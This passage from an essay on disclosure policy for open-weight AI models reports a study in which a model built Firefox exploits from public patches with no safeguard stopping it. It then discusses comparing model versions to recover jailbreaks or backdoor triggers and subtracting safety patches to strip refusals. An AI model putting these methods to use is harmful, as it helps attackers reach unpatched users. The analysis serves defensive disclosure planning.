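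Anthropic could restrict access to Mythos Preview, but in October 2026 the research group Epoch AI showed that an open-weight model could do similar work. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* how they used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. Mozilla, which makes the browser, puts fixes in its public source code before it sends them to users. It describes them there as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German news report.

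The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public when that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. Without further help, the model identified which changes fixed security problems, chose vulnerabilities to combine and built a web page that could steal a file from a visitor's computer just by being opened.

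GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. No safeguard stopped the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but otherwise behaved as real attackers would.

The price is slightly misleading, since the researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. All the attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished vulnerability, which Epoch AI reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159. The researchers spent about another $100,000 trying similar attacks on Google's Chrome, without success. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

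### What the Firefox result can show about weights

Epoch AI studied flaws in a browser rather than in a model, with a model as the attacker's tool. The result is strong evidence that attackers can use a fix against people who haven't received it yet, and that the original developer of an open-weight model can't cut off attackers' access to a capable assistant. It also suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on a vague description to hide a fix.

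The same method should work on the text files that come with a model. If a developer removes a malicious instruction from a chat template, anyone can compare the two versions and read the deleted line. A fix to the program that runs the model is even closer to the Firefox case, because it is ordinary code.

The result shows much less about changes to the weights. The changed numbers in a retrained model don't directly reveal a prompt or a trigger the way a few changed lines in a program may reveal the mistake. An attacker could instead send thousands of candidate prompts to the old and new models and look for those that work only on the old one. That seems practical for a jailbreak from a known family, but it would be much harder for a backdoor with an unusual trigger. Nobody has shown what either search would cost.

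Some repairs to weights reveal something useful to attackers, who could, for example, subtract Han and Takahashi's safety patch. But this mainly helps people who already have a copy of the model and could remove its refusals anyway.

Slow updates would make any successful search more damaging. The Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues studied were released a median of 19 days after their code was published. Firefox then updates itself, but a downloaded model usually doesn't, so an attacker who worked out the flaw from a corrected revision could still find vulnerable products a year later.

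### Full, delayed and restricted publication

Delaying publication gives selected defenders time to act, but it doesn't protect the people they can't reach. In a hypothetical example, a thousand companies use a model, and half of them depend on serving companies that will install any fix. Of the other half, 22% will install it. Everyone who installs the fix does so one month after hearing about it, and the fix works completely. The probability of a successful attack over a year is 0.10 if the method stays secret and 0.15 or 0.40 once it is public.

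| What the finder does | Successful attacks in a year if the probability rises to 0.15 | If it rises to 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | 100 | 100 |
| Publishes everything at once | 66 | 176 |
| Tells serving companies, then publishes everything a month later | 63 | 155 |
| Tells only the serving companies | 54 | 54 |
| Tells serving companies, then publishes a warning and fix that raise the probability only to 0.12 | 52 | 52 |

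A month's delay helps only a little here, because 390 companies never install the fix and remain exposed when the details come out. Withholding the working prompt helps more. Publishing a warning without the prompt works best, because it reaches more integrators while giving attackers little help. If attackers could reconstruct the jailbreak from the warning, the results in the last row would be similar to those for delayed publication.

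The case for full publication is stronger when attackers already have the prompt, or when the developer has ignored the report and only public pressure will produce a fix. Full publication also lets outsiders check the finder's claim. For a new jailbreak that affects many unprotected copies, the finder can usually get most of these benefits by publishing a list of affected versions, the results and the available protection, and letting a few independent people verify the attack itself.

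Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly recommend letting finders describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a reasonable period has passed, while keeping full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. For open-weight models, that period would have to end on a fixed date, since some copies will never receive the fix.

0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme, publishes summaries of jailbreaks and restricts access to the details. This lets security teams learn that a problem exists without making a working prompt public. But how much this helps defenders depends on who gets the details. FAR.AI, for example, offers its unredacted report to governments, AI safety institutes, developers of frontier models and established security researchers. A small company with a chatbot built on Llama isn't on that list, even though it may need the information more than a large developer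 does.

Restricted access can also create bad incentives if the intermediary profits from it. As Shostack notes in *Towards an Economic Analysis of Disclosure*, Karthik Kannan and colleagues modelled a market with an intermediary, people who find flaws to report them, and people who find flaws to exploit them. Kannan and Telang concluded that an unregulated, profit-seeking intermediary would almost always serve society worse than a public coordinator like CERT/CC, because it could gain from leaking information about vulnerabilities. This theoretical result is about software and isn't evidence that 0DIN leaks anything, but it suggests that an intermediary should publish rules about who can see a prompt and when.

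An intermediary could also test products for integrators that aren't allowed to see the prompt. It would send the attack to each product and report how often it worked. But the integrator could find the prompt in its own logs, so an attacker could get it by pretending to be an integrator. The intermediary could avoid this by running the integrator's model on its own machines, but then the integrator would have to hand over its fine-tuned weights.
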